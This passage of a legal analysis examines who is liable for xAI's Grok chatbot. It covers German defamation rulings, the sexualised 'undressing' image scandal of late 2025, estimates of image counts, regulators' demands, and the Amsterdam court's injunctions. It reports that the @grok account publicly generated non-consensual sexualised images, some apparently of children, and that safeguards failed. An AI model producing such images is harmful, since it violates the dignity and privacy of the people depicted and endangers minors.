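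The part of the objection about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because an injunction of this kind requires no fault. The Munich court stated that whoever causes the infringement can be ordered to stop, whether or not they are to blame, so it doesn't matter that nobody at xAI read the post. That would matter for damages, where the objection may well succeed against a company that took reasonable care. The Munich court's main approach also avoids the problem with the word "adoption". It treated the overview as Google's own statement from the beginning, so there was no outsider's statement to adopt. That description suits @grok better than the Hamburg court's fallback does.

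The point about prompts is harder to dismiss, because if a user tells @grok to repeat an insult word for word, the insult has a human author and the account looks more like a tool. The Hamburg court did not consider how far the user's request had shaped the answer. Its reasoning about special factual weight would also be less convincing if readers could see that a user had dictated the post.

The Munich court's treatment of free speech is also awkward. The judges held that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but that this protection carried little weight because an algorithm produced the text and it expressed nobody's conviction. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement when deciding liability, but hardly as Google's opinion when weighing free speech. This is defensible, since liability here depends on who caused the harm and free speech protects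 people who have something to express, but a higher court might still want a better explanation.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in a case about false claims by a chatbot on a medical practice's website, rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) adds that the judgment was not final and that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore soon rule on the question. The case arose under consumer and competition law. Because the defendant ran a website for doctors and was not an AI laboratory, the judgment supports the idea that a company answers for the bot it presents to the public, even if building models is not its business.

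### Would the reasoning reach the host?

If xAI ran @grok on an unrelated company's platform, the Hamburg reasoning would not make that platform directly liable. The ruling rested on two grounds, that xAI operated the account and that it presented the statements there. The platform would display the posts, but if displaying a post meant adopting it, the platform would have adopted every user's posts.

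The host would still have to act once it knew of a violation. In LG Frankfurt (2022), a case against Twitter, a regional court held that a platform with specific notice of such a violation must examine it and also remove essentially identical posts. That judgment was open to appeal when the court published it. Under this approach, Campact could have reported @grok's post to the platform and, if nothing happened, sought an injunction against the platform too. Such an order would work better when a human keeps reposting the same sentence than when a model phrases the claim differently each time, since the host cannot change the model.

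X's position is less clear, because X offers Grok to its users as an enhancement of its service. A claimant could argue that the average user therefore sees @grok's replies as coming from X, and could cite the Munich court's emphasis on the company that introduces an AI and offers it to the public. But in the same passage the judges also relied on Google's control over the algorithms, and xAI controls Grok's. Google both offered the AI and controlled its algorithms, so the judges did not have to decide which mattered more. To hold X directly liable for @grok's words, a court would have to go beyond both the Hamburg and Munich rulings.

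Claimants have a practical reason to ask for that step. The Munich court declined to limit its injunction to Germany, because EU countries recognise one another's civil judgments. An order against XIUC, in Dublin, could benefit from the same rules, but an order against a Nevada company would not. American courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech standards. The Hamburg reasoning therefore works best against the Nevada company, from which a German claimant may find it hardest to collect a fine.

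## The image editing of December 2025 and January 2026

At the end of 2025, users began asking @grok to undress people in photographs, and the account published millions of sexualised images, according to available estimates. Most of the later legal action is based on these events: the European Commission's proceedings against X, investigations in Britain, Ireland and France, several American lawsuits, and a Dutch court's March 2026 ban, summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

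### How the feature spread

The fullest chronology is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. From August 2024 Grok could make pictures, at first only in the private chat in X. xAI gave the @grok account the same ability in March 2025, and about a month later the account could also edit existing pictures. In July, five months before the scandal, xAI moved every version of Grok to a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face, so @grok could now alter a photograph and keep the person recognisable.

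On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Other reports date the announcement to around 29 December. The button sent users to grok.com to edit the picture, and they could then download the result or post it on X. A person could therefore start under X's terms and finish under xAI's, on a site xAI runs. The @grok account instead posted the altered version directly in the thread.

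On 1 January, for instance, @grok edited a New Year's Eve photograph posted by the musician Julie Yukari, replacing her red dress with a bikini. Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* (2026) recounts her case and adds that Reuters counted 102 public requests for bikini edits in ten minutes.

The companies told the Canadian regulator that they became aware of the problem on 28 December, and X Corp. says it started its crisis protocol that day. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest then surged. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the platform's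 history, without mentioning the images.

@grok also posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. The Canadian report dates the apology to 28 December, but *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) gives 31 December. It is unclear whether an employee or the model wrote the apology, so it is weaker evidence of xAI's position than the company's apology of July 2025.

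### Three rounds of restrictions

The companies limited the tool in steps, and the steps did not cover every version of Grok.

| Date | The @grok account | The chat in X | grok.com and the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Images for paying subscribers only; according to xAI, also a block on sexualised images of identifiable people | Apparently no change | No change |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers; no generating such images where they are illegal | No generating such images where they are illegal | Absent from X's announcement; according to xAI, the same block as on the account |
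| 20 January | According to X's Brazilian subsidiary, a worldwide block on non-consensual images of real people | Apparently the same | Unclear |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that non-paying users could still make images in the standalone app on 9 January. X's announcement of 14 January, quoted by DW, named "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" but not the website or the app. xAI later told the Canadian regulator that it had extended its block to both that same day. Conger and colleagues, writing on 22 January, found that the website and the app still produced sexual content in private. Both accounts could be true if xAI had blocked only images of identifiable people. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* (2026) mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people, so the block probably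 existed but worked badly.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. xAI told Canada that it had blocked sexualised images of identifiable people on the account on 8 January and everywhere else on 14 January. X's Brazilian subsidiary told Brazil that "comprehensive technical solutions" came only on 20 January. Even that date may be too early. Dias describes a test in which six Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves to Grok in the middle and at the end of January. Grok sexualised them in 29 of 43 attempts.

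The measures had some effect on the public account. According to the Canadian report, the campaign group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of @grok's images around the turn of the year, but in about a tenth by 13 and 14 January. A paywall alone would probably reduce the number of images more than the share that were sexualised, so xAI's first block probably caused part of the drop in that share.

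### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI-assisted classification, CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, and judged that 101 of them probably showed children. Applied to the total, these shares give about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that "appear to depict children", in the words of a CCDH statement carried by LexisNexis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the sample results.

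If the sample was random, the larger figure has a margin of error of only about 1% either way. The smaller figure is based on 101 pictures, so its range is wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification is the bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach picture fits that definition, and an image can meet it without being illegal anywhere. The person does not have to be real or to have objected, and ages were judged from appearance.

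Later accounts have left out these qualifications. The estimate averages one sexualised image of an apparent child every 41 seconds over the 11 days. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that the tool had created "child sexual abuse material" at that rate, but CCDH's count does not establish that the images met that legal definition. The Canadian regulator took no position on the number but did conclude that child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images had been present on the companies' platforms, partly because the companies did not deny it.

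A separate measurement is useful because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images that @grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children, so the two results are compatible. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' study of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

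X Corp. and xAI attributed the problem to "adversarial users" who had deliberately got round the safeguards. Some people surely did, but when around half of everything @grok published was sexualised, the safeguards can hardly have been stopping ordinary requests. @grok also produced far more sexualised images than other leading sites for such material. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour from @grok over one day, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites.

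### Generating, publishing and leaving up

Each of these images involved up to three acts: the model generated it, the account published it as a reply, and the companies left it online. The companies' power to intervene differed with each act.

xAI had the most control over generation. It told the Canadian regulator that it filters both requests and outputs. Salvaggio adds other points at which a developer can intervene, such as the choice of training data and the hidden rewriting of a user's request before the image model receives it. X Corp. controls none of these, although it could presumably have removed the "Edit Image" button from its own pages.

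Either company could have stopped publication. The Canadian report identifies xAI as the operator of the @grok account and X Corp. as the provider of the private chat in X. This is better evidence than the Hamburg court's bare finding, because the regulator received written submissions from both companies, and xAI described the account as in many ways "like any other user account on X". As operator, xAI could have switched off automatic posting and still let the model make images. X Corp. could have suspended the account, as it had in August 2025. Salvaggio also points out that Grok already marked some images as unsuitable for work, so viewers had to click to see them. The software that recognised these images as sensitive could also have been used to keep them off the platform.

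Neither company had properly examined this step in advance. X Corp. assessed the privacy risks of the earlier image model but did not update the assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but left out the @grok account, which it regarded as merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The regulator disagreed, because @grok's images are public from the start. xAI's argument is right about the technology, since the same model makes the same picture, but it does not account for the harm that publication adds.

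Both companies could also take an image down. Engadget reports that 29% of the sampled images that appeared to show sexualised children were still online on 15 January. X told the Brazilian authorities that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. If those figures are worldwide, the number of removed posts is less than 0.2% of the number of sexualised images that CCDH estimated, though many of the remaining images may not have broken X's rules.

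### "The same consequences"

xAI at first answered journalists' questions with the phrase "legacy media lies". On 4 January X's safety team set out a position, which Musk echoed. Anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In practice this meant removing posts, suspending accounts and reporting some users to the police. The limit to paying subscribers followed the same thinking, since its stated purpose was to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool.

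There is a good case for punishing these users. They chose the victim and asked for the image, and many of them must have known that the person would object. But requesting an image from @grok differs from uploading one in two ways. An uploader has normally seen the picture before deciding to publish it, whereas @grok composed and published its picture in one automatic step. An uploader can also delete the post, but a user who regretted a request to @grok could delete only the request, because the reply belonged to another account. The person in the picture had even less power. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself that Conger and colleagues describe. She could report the post, and then had to wait for one of the two companies to act.

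Both companies nevertheless defended the position before the Canadian regulator. X Corp. argued that any use of personal information to generate and share the images was "initiated and determined by the user". xAI likewise attributed the use to whoever typed the prompt. Both added that they did not need the consent of the people depicted, because users were acting for personal or artistic purposes. The regulator replied that users supplied the prompts and pictures, but the companies collected them and turned them into new images with a commercial tool they had built and deployed. It therefore held both companies accountable. The regulator's view seems sounder, at least for privacy law, where a user's guilt does not remove the duties of a company that handles the data.

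X's own rules also make its position harder to defend. Its Brazilian subsidiary wrote that @grok was subject to the "same review, rules and policies" as any other account. Brazil's authorities quoted X's policy on intimate images, under which X immediately and permanently suspends any account it identifies as the original publisher of intimate media made or shared without consent. @grok was the original publisher of the images in the replies. X could argue that the policy covers explicit images and that many of the pictures showed swimwear, but that argument would not apply to the worst ones. There is no sign that X suspended @grok over them.

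### Five governments and the answers they got

| Government | Addressed to | Demand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | X | A report on action taken within 72 hours, and a review of Grok's technology and governance | X's public warning to users followed on 4 January |
| Malaysia | X Corp. and xAI LLC | Effective technical and moderation safeguards | X Corp. replied, relying mainly on reports from users |
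| Indonesia | No company named in the minister's statement on the block | An end to sexual deepfakes made without consent | Not stated |
| Brazil | X Brasil Internet Ltda. | Immediate safeguards in every version of Grok, removal of existing images, monthly reports, a complaints channel and a privacy assessment | xAI operates @grok, and X Brasil cannot intervene |
| Canada | X Corp. and xAI, in separate complaints | Suspension of Grok Imagine until the companies proved their safeguards, plus audits, monitoring and progress reports | The companies refused the suspension and accepted the rest |

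In a notice described by Tech Digest, India's ministry asked X to review how Grok processed prompts and generated images. xAI was responsible for most of that work, so the ministry was asking X, as the host, to account for a system that xAI had developed.

Malaysia wrote to both companies on 3 and 8 January. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that X Corp replied on 7 and 9 January. The regulator complained that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. This is roughly what one would expect from a host answering alone, since reporting is the part of the process it runs. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January. A day earlier, Indonesia's minister had called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, in a statement quoted by DW.

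Two days later the regulator announced legal action against both X Corp. and xAI, as MLex's *Malaysia regulator moves toward legal action against X, xAI over Grok content* (2026) reports. It later lifted the block after a meeting at which, according to The Vibes, "the X platform confirmed" that the necessary measures were in place. The assurance again came from X, although xAI was largely responsible for building the safeguards.

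On 20 January, Brazil's federal prosecutors (MPF), consumer protection secretariat (Senacon) and data protection agency (ANPD) sent X's local subsidiary, X Brasil, a joint recommendation and gave it until 27 January to reply. The three bodies argued that X was a co-author of the images and not just an intermediary, because the images resulted from users' prompts and from a tool that X had created and offered to the public. X Brasil replied on the last day that xAI LLC operated the @grok profile, that X Brasil was independent of both X Corp. and xAI, and that it "does not possess technical or legal means to intervene" in the platform.

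The answer is partly convincing, because the authorities were wrong to say that X created the tool and a local office may well lack access to the platform's controls. But it explains only why X Brasil could not act. X Corp. could remove posts and, by the group's own account, had removed thousands. The distinction between companies also matters less under Brazilian law than the letter suggests. The country's internet law applies to a foreign company if another member of its group has an establishment in Brazil. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further and used bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, to collect fines that X owed.

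The Brazilian authorities were not satisfied, and on 11 February they ordered X to prove within five days that it had put safeguards in place and threatened daily fines. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a plan for the October elections submitted to the electoral court in August, again describes Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, as a distinct company and repeats that the subsidiary cannot intervene in X or Grok. It also lists Grok's safeguards among the measures that protect the election and promises coordination with both companies.

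Canada came closest to separating the roles. Its privacy commissioner opened one complaint against X Corp. and another against xAI, and his June 2026 report sets out which company provides which version of Grok. But he combined the two analyses of responsibility, held that the findings applied equally to both companies, and addressed all the recommendations to them together. He did not say which company should have stopped @grok from posting. The companies promised quarterly reports with evidence that their safeguards work. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that the commissioner cannot issue orders under current law. He therefore could not compel the companies to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime.

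## The Amsterdam judgment: a separate order for each company

The Canadian commissioner dealt with X Corp. and xAI together and could not compel either of them. A judge in Amsterdam had already issued separate, binding orders to xAI, X Corp. and XIUC on 26 March 2026, each backed by a penalty of €100,000 a day. The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) describes this as one of the first times a judge had addressed xAI's responsibility for such tools.

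Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, brought the case because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It chose summary proceedings (*kort geding*), in which a judge rules provisionally on an urgent matter. The Hamburg order against xAI was also provisional, but the Amsterdam court held a hearing, and all three companies defended themselves.

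### Who could sue, and in which court

Offlimits could sue on behalf of the people in the pictures because Dutch law lets a foundation protect the similar interests of others in court, provided that its statutes commit it to those interests and it safeguards them properly. In its judgment, *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), Rechtbank Amsterdam applied a lighter version of this test because Offlimits pursued a public aim and asked for no damages. Offlimits did not have to name victims or show how many it represented, and it could also act for future victims.

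Under the law, a foundation should also try talking to the other side before it sues. The companies objected that Offlimits had hardly tried, but the judge rejected the objection. Offlimits had written to them on 4 February to demand that they stop, and their lawyers replied on 6 March, ten days after Offlimits had served its summonses.

Offlimits found a single court with jurisdiction over both xAI and XIUC, which the man in the riot example would also need. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows people to sue a controller, the company that decides why and how to use their data, in the country where they live. The judge treated XIUC and xAI as controllers based on the companies' own privacy policies. A Dutch rule that lets a court hear closely connected claims together gave the court jurisdiction over X Corp. and over the part of the case against xAI that did not depend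 on the GDPR.

This reasoning has weak points. The judgment describes Offlimits as the person whose data are at stake, but the GDPR protects only human beings. XIUC's policy, as the judge cites it, concerns people who use X, but a woman in an edited photograph may have no account there. Jahangir thinks the judge applied the logic of *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court held an online marketplace responsible as a controller for personal data in a user's advertisement. But the judgment does not cite that ruling, and it uses the companies' role as controllers only to establish that the court may hear the case.

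### A denial and a test

Both sides said they wanted to stop child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of real people made without their consent. They disagreed on whether the companies were doing enough and whether a court needed to threaten them with penalties.

In their letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted either kind of image. They cited safeguards of 4 January for images of children and of 20 January for images of real people. The two sides met on 9 March. The same day, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real person and, with a plain request, got Grok to make a sexualised video from it. Grok did not check whether the person had agreed.

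The judge wrote that the test took place on the same day as the categorical denial. According to the judgment's chronology, the denial came three days before the test, but this hardly weakens the point.

The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok in X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. The companies had also said they never tested requests mentioning the ages of minors, because that is illegal, so it was hard to see how they could be certain such requests always failed. The judge also wondered why the January measures apparently covered Grok in X and the website but not the standalone app.

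The judgment does not state which version of Grok made the video, and this gap matters for the orders against X. Offlimits wrote that it had used free and paid "Grok accounts", which suggests the app or the website, whereas the companies repeated the requests in Grok-in-X. Both results could therefore be right, in which case Offlimits had shown that xAI's safeguards failed somewhere, but not that they failed inside X.

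This was enough for the judge, because the test throughout was whether justified doubt remained about the safeguards. That is a low threshold for the claimant, but it seems fair in this case, since only the companies can examine their filters properly, and a ban on something they said was impossible should have burdened them little.

### Two legal grounds and one answer to "the user did it"

The judge needed two legal grounds because the images were of two kinds. Making a sexualised picture of a real person without consent breaches the GDPR because the picture uses that person's data. A picture of an invented child may not contain anyone's data, so for child sexual abuse material the judge applied Dutch tort law, which also prohibits conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour in society. Making it possible to generate such material violates those standards. Offlimits had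 submitted generated images of a girl it estimated to be about 14. The judge could not determine the age of a fictional person and left open whether those images were illegal, but concluded that users could still test the limits.

The companies argued, as they later would in Canada, that the user makes the image and Grok is merely the instrument. The judge did not decide whether they were right, and the bans do not depend on whether xAI is liable alongside its users. A court can order a company to prevent harm even if the company is not liable for it. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in its English translation, calls xAI "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images" because xAI controls what Grok can do as an image generator.

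The Amsterdam judge based the decision on who could stop the next image, whereas the Hamburg court asked whose statement a post was. On the Amsterdam basis, it does not matter who runs @grok, whether anybody at xAI saw the picture, or how much the user contributed. But the judgment offers little help to a victim who wants compensation. The judge did find that the companies plausibly contribute, unlawfully and culpably, to a climate of abuse online, but that finding is provisional and concerns the general climate, so a woman who sought damages for a particular picture would still have to prove her case.

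The judge also called xAI an "internet intermediary", a lenient description of a company whose own model generates the pictures. The label did not protect xAI from an injunction, because EU law allows injunctions even against intermediaries that are exempt from liability. It might help xAI on appeal, because EU law also forbids courts from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything that passes through their services.

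xAI has continued to point to users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first case of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. On the Amsterdam reasoning such a user could be liable and xAI could still be under an order to prevent the next case. A British court may soon consider a similar request. Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The developer, by then named SpaceXSI, filed a defence denying liability, as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports.

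### The three orders

| Company | What it may not do | Which images count |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute the images | Sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express permission; in the Netherlands, child sexual abuse material as Dutch law defines it |
| XIUC | Offer Grok as part of X while Grok breaches a ban on xAI | Both kinds |
| X Corp. | Offer Grok as part of X while Grok breaches the first ban on xAI | Only images of people living in the Netherlands |

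The order against X Corp. is narrower because X Corp. does not provide X in the Netherlands. Suppose a user in Texas uses Grok to undress a woman in a picture, and the picture spreads on X in the United States. If the woman lives in Utrecht, she is still harmed there, so the judge considered that a Dutch court could act. If the same user generates an image of an invented child and it circulates only outside the Netherlands, there is no victim in the Netherlands, and the judge held that a Dutch court could not rule on whether spreading it is lawful. The order against XIUC has no such limit because XIUC does provide X in the Netherlands.

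Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. The orders set no deadline for this confirmation, although Jahangir mentions one of ten working days. A company that fails to comply owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The orders repeat the amount and the cap for each company, so the total could reach €30 million after 100 days, a small sum for a group that was worth $1.25 trillion when SpaceX bought xAI. DutchNews.nl (2026) describes the penalty less precisely, as a fine for every infringement, and *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) mentions a single cap.

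The penalty against XIUC may be the easiest to collect because XIUC is in the EU. However, a Dutch court must fix the final amount before an Irish court can enforce it.

The judgment is carelessly drafted in places. The paragraphs requiring letters from X Corp. and XIUC cite the wrong earlier paragraphs. The orders against the hosts apply while "Grok" breaches a ban, but Grok is a product and the bans bind xAI. The meaning is still clear enough, and a Dutch court can correct obvious mistakes.

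### From the developer to the host

xAI's control over the image generator cannot justify an order against XIUC or X Corp., because neither controls it. The judge reached them in two steps. As long as there was doubt about whether Grok could make unlawful images, there was also doubt about whether people could easily share them on X. And the two services were closely integrated, with buttons that took a picture from X to Grok and back again.

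Beck and Nussbaum (2026), in *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, had raised a similar concern in February from the standpoint of German criminal law. In their view, the problem goes beyond individual misconduct when one platform has the power to generate images, spread them and design the system. The Amsterdam judge treated that combination of powers as a reason to include the hosts, but gave them a different duty from the developer's. xAI must prevent Grok's unlawful outputs, and the hosts must withdraw Grok if xAI fails. Golunova's statement that both X and xAI must prevent those outputs is therefore not strictly correct.

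The judgment treats the @grok account as part of Grok's presence on X, so withdrawing Grok would presumably mean suspending the account or blocking its replies, as well as removing the private chat and the editing button. The orders do not require XIUC or X Corp. to delete images that are already online. xAI may not "distribute" images of Dutch residents, and it arguably still does so while @grok's old replies stay up, but the judge did not address this. If Grok were withdrawn from X, users could still make a picture on grok.com and upload it to X.

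### Could a host escape with better filters?

The judge noted that X Corp. and XIUC had neither claimed nor shown that their measures against spreading unlawful images went further than Grok's measures against making them. This suggests that a host with strong evidence about its own filters might avoid such an order. The two companies argued only that the claims against xAI should fail, that they had told Offlimits enough, and that they were willing to talk.

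X's own controls may not have offered much protection. The judgment quotes a *Guardian* report from January in which journalists posted a Grok video of this kind to X and saw no sign of moderation. In September 2026, PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reported that Grok was by then more tightly restricted but that X still could not control what its users posted. It drew on investigations by the *New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. If that is right, X's controls are weaker than Grok's.

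The order makes no exception for a host that improves its filters after the judgment. XIUC must stop offering Grok while Grok breaches either ban, and xAI can breach a ban without X's involvement. Suppose the standalone app digitally undresses a woman in Utrecht and the picture never leaves the user's phone. Read literally, the order then requires XIUC to remove Grok from X, even if X's filters would have caught the picture. This goes further than the judge's reasoning, which was about how easily images could spread through X. An order that let XIUC keep Grok as long as XIUC reliably blocked the images would have matched that reasoning better, but it would have been harder for Offlimits to check.

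### An order that depends on another company's conduct

DutchNews.nl said it was unclear how keeping Grok off X would work in practice. XIUC can at least do it without xAI's help, so it is able to comply with the order. The order also gives XIUC a reason to put pressure on xAI, which matters if one doubts that X would otherwise act against a sister company.

XIUC may not know when its duty begins. xAI can breach its ban in a private chat that nobody at XIUC sees, and XIUC would owe money from that day. If xAI fixes the fault the next morning, Grok is allowed back on X until someone finds another gap. Taken literally, the order would require XIUC to switch Grok off and on according to events it learns about late or never. Dutch courts interpret orders with penalties in light of their purpose, so a judge would probably not punish XIUC for a single breach it could not have known about. But XIUC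 would have to rely on that leniency, because the order applies whether or not it knows of a breach.

Common ownership makes the arrangement more tolerable. SpaceX can make xAI tell XIUC about every failure, and it bears the cost whichever subsidiary pays. An unrelated host would need a contract requiring the developer to warn it promptly of failures and reimburse any penalties. The host would also have a better defence if the model posted from an ordinary account, without the buttons and shared functions that the Amsterdam judge relied on.

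### If perfect compliance is impossible

The companies told the court that Grok could no longer generate the images, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge found these statements contradictory and replied that the companies would never owe a penalty if the images were impossible to make.

That rebuts the first claim but not the second, which is probably true. Filters for image models make mistakes, and people keep finding new ways around them, but the ban has no exception for reasonable effort or a low failure rate. If xAI cannot exclude every unlawful picture, the only sure way to comply is to remove the capability, for instance by refusing to edit photographs of people at all. This would also stop users from changing the background of their own holiday pictures.

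The strictness is defensible for this type of harm. The lost edits are a minor inconvenience compared with the injury to the people in the pictures, and a simple request was enough to produce the video of 9 March. The same approach would be much harder to justify for false statements, because the objection about overly strict moderation is stronger there.

The order prohibits sexual images made with "the functionality" that undresses people. xAI could also argue that once it has removed this functionality, it does not breach the ban when a determined user briefly gets past the safeguards. A court would have to rule on that argument if Offlimits tried to collect a penalty.

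### Does the ban apply worldwide?

Offlimits (2026) announced that Grok may no longer offer the function "anywhere in the world", because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir the same. *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026) is more cautious, reporting it as Offlimits' argument that X will in effect have to disable the function everywhere.

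The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is, so it is not a worldwide ban. A user in Brazil who has Grok undress a woman living in Utrecht triggers the penalty. If a user in Amsterdam does this to a woman living in Antwerp, the penalty does not apply, although the image may well be illegal for other reasons. DutchNews.nl understates the order's scope when it writes that the ban covers only images spread in the Netherlands, since the order on undressing images does not require them to be spread there.

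Offlimits' view is fairly convincing as a prediction of what the companies would have to do. SpaceX tells investors in its *S-1/A* that the group applies "market-specific restrictions" to some kinds of content where local law requires them. But blocking requests from Dutch users would not be enough, because the order depends on where the person in the photograph lives, which neither the photograph nor the user's location reveals. The safest course is to refuse undressing edits for everyone, and the companies said they had done so worldwide in January. Even so, Offlimits could collect a penalty over an undressing image only by showing that the person in it lives in the Netherlands.

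### Since March 2026

Neither side appears to have announced an appeal, published a compliance letter or reported a penalty. The companies had four weeks to appeal, until 23 April, and an appeal would not by itself have suspended the orders. They may have appealed without announcing it, or decided to accept the judgment. Offlimits may have received the letters and kept them private. Under Dutch law, a claim to a penalty expires six months after the day it fell due unless the claimant interrupts that period, so Offlimits may already be unable to claim penalties for any breaches in the spring.

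The limit to people living in the Netherlands now matters less. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that an EU-wide ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026, and asks whether Europe needed another rule or only better enforcement of its existing ones.

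## British, Irish and French investigations: which company each can reach

Offlimits chose its own defendants and sued all three companies, but regulators and prosecutors can pursue only those whom their law covers. On 3 February 2026, three authorities acted over Grok, each against different targets. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explained why it was investigating XIUC and not xAI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, opened investigations into both. In Paris, police searched X's office and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk.

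| Who is acting | Law | Against whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | XIUC | Open; no provisional decision by mid-October |
| ICO | UK data-protection law | XIUC and X.AI LLC | No known outcome |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, on training data | GDPR | XIUC | No known decision |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, on images | GDPR | XIUC | No known decision |
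| Jess Asato, member of parliament | UK privacy and data-protection law | X.AI LLC | Defence dated 29 October |
| Paris prosecutors and investigating judges | French criminal law | X Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp., xAI, Musk and Linda Yaccarino | Judicial investigation under way; no known trial |

### Why Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. It is examining whether XIUC assessed the risk that illegal images would spread on X, did enough to reduce that risk, and took the images down quickly. In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that it had considered investigating xAI too, but that the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images.

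xAI's being American is not the obstacle. The Act applies to services with links to the UK, as Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, explains, and XIUC is a foreign company as well. The obstacle is the kind of service xAI offers. Broadly, the Act regulates services on which users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the internet and cannot produce pornography falls outside it altogether.

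Grok searches the internet and can produce sexual images, so parts of the standalone service may well be covered. But the duties about illegal content extend only to what users share with each other or encounter through search results, which excludes an image that a model makes in a private chat without searching.

Suppose a man in Leeds has Grok undress a colleague in a photograph. If he does it in the Grok app and keeps the picture, Ofcom has no company to investigate for illegal content. If he then posts the picture on X, Ofcom can ask whether XIUC did enough to keep it off the platform. If he asks @grok, the picture appears on X immediately and the same question arises. xAI's safeguards failed in the same way each time, yet the Act gives Ofcom a case only against the host, and only when the picture reaches other people. (The man may have committed a crime in all three situations, because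 creating such an image, or asking for one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026.)

Ofcom could still pursue xAI under one rule, which requires services that publish pornography to use effective age checks. In February it was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance, but it does not appear to have opened an investigation since. Age checks would keep children from seeing sexual images but would not help the colleague in Leeds.

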